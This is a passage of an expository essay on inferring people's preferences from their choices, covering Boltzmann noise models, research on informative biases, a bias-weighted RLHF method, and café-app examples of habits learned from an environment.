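One suggestion is to look at how a person reaches a decision. For example, Alice might call Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning is different. Reading that reasoning from her brain would require knowing what the brain's signals stand for, which is itself a hard problem.

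Response times offer a cruder view of how people choose. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies its method to choices between sooner and later payments, using 100 choices per person to fit the model and 40 to test it. Adding response times improved the predictions and made people appear more patient than their choices alone suggested. The method still relies on an assumption about how preferences affect speed, so response times add evidence, but a model of the person is still needed.

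### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. In one of their simulations, a driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars however much she cares about speed, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake if she cares a lot about speed and merges if she cares less. The simulation allowed four possible sets of preferences, and observing the short-sighted driver was roughly as useful as narrowing the four to two.

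Random mistakes can also help a machine learn what people want. Suppose one person prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit and another prefers it by 3. If they never make mistakes, both choose tea every time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the first chooses tea about 73 percent of the time and the second about 95 percent, so the machine can infer the strength of each preference from how often the person mistakenly chooses coffee.

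Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small artificial environments. For seven of them, some degree of the bias made preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did, given enough data. But the program had to model the right kind of bias. When it treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had not used their behaviour at all and kept its initial guess. Modelling the right kind of bias, even without its exact strength, often gave much better results.

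These people were simulated, so the researchers could give the program the right model. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when nobody can do that. Some shortcuts also reveal less about what people want. The man's choices between flats show that rent comes first for him, but not how much extra travel he would accept to save £50.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. Suppose the average enjoyment she loses by not always choosing her favourite shrinks towards zero over time. A program can then find her favourite by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But no program can be sure of learning how much she likes the alternatives. If she settles on thrillers, she might like comedies almost as much, or she might hate them.

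A program can learn more about a person's preferences if she comes to estimate her own enjoyment accurately and still chooses with some randomness. The woman with the lunch app meets neither condition, because she keeps losing a little enjoyment by tapping the top name and never learns to stop.

### Correcting human feedback

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply the defect view directly to the training of language models. They assume that people have true preferences which biases may hide. Another language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a bias, and the training then uses a separate β for each comparison:

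β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the level of suspected bias at which a comparison starts to lose much of its influence, and k controls how sharply it does so. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with a 10 percent chance of bias gets a β of about 0.98, and one with a 90 percent chance gets about 0.02. Horter and colleagues tested this on simulated feedback in which the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. They report that the resulting models chose unbiased answers more often than models trained in the usual way.

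The method suits questions with a known answer, such as the Linda problem, which is one of the examples given for it. But the relative probability of statements about Linda isn't a matter of preference, and developers who accept the conjunction rule can work it out without feedback. On matters of taste, the second model has to classify choices as biased without a known correct answer. Giving a choice less weight also doesn't show what the person wants instead. If the program discounted every order from café A, it would stop inferring that the woman loves A, but it would learn little about how much she likes B.

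Horter and colleagues add that language models lack the limits on time and resources that lead people to use heuristics. But a system that has seen a new user make only five choices still has very little data about that user, however fast it runs.

Language models also use shortcuts when they reason about preferences. Suppose a woman ranks four gifts, and a model has to say whether she would prefer the first and fourth together or the second and third. Her ranking doesn't settle this. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually choose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, a rule much like take-the-best. They applied the rule without mentioning it in 70 to 100 percent of their answers to such questions, and stated it as an assumption in at most 17 percent. Someone relying on an answer that left the rule out would not know that the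 model had filled a gap in her preferences.

### What the environment adds

If people learn heuristics that work for them, as the ecological view holds, then knowing where someone learned a heuristic provides a different kind of evidence about what she was trying to achieve.

Suppose the woman picked up her habit on an older app that ranked cafés by customers' food ratings. The top café had better food than the next one 80 percent of the time but was cheaper only half the time. Tapping the top name helped people find good food but didn't help them save money, so her habit is evidence that she cares about food. If the new app sells its top place to the highest bidder, a program with access to this history could recommend B even though she has ordered from A 90 times.

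Under the Boltzmann model, her habit counts as a preference for A. Horter and colleagues' method would give the habit less weight if the judging model classified it as a bias. Here the habit is a clue to her goal, though it may be ambiguous. If the top cafés on the old app also delivered faster 80 percent of the time, the habit would fit a wish for speed equally well. Developers have the same difficulty with the CoinRun agent, because running to the right fitted both reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

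### Which environment, and whose goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann considered a related idea, that many biases might be the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. This objection is strong for a taste for sugar but weaker for a habit someone learned last year while ordering lunch on an app, because her enjoyment of the lunches presumably helped to shape it.

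But their main result applies to environments as well as planners. A habit of tapping the top name in a café app suits someone who wants to save money if the app lists the cheapest cafés first, or someone who likes trying new places if it lists the newest first. If a program can assume any environment, it can infer almost any goal from the same habit. It also has to assume that the habit suited some environment, which isn't always true. In Pohl's experiment on Swiss cities, people kept relying on recognition even when it didn't help them answer the question.

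The person's beliefs about her surroundings matter too, and her behaviour doesn't fully reveal them either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as something an observer can only partly identify, which limits predictions of what the agent will do when conditions change.

The ecological view lets researchers collect evidence on part of the identification problem, though it doesn't solve it. Nobody can observe a planner directly, but an app's records show how the app sorted cafés, just as Goldstein and Gigerenzer could count how often a newspaper mentioned each city. The records can't show whether a user still wants what her habit once helped her get. A man who started smoking to fit in at school may still smoke after he has stopped caring what his classmates think.

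A program could check by telling the woman that café A pays to appear at the top. If she switches to B, she probably wanted good food, and if she stays with A, she may like it or may not want to think about lunch. This is a modest version of Yudkowsky's proposal, because the program learns what she would choose if she knew one more fact, and she can answer for herself. Her answer still needs some interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.
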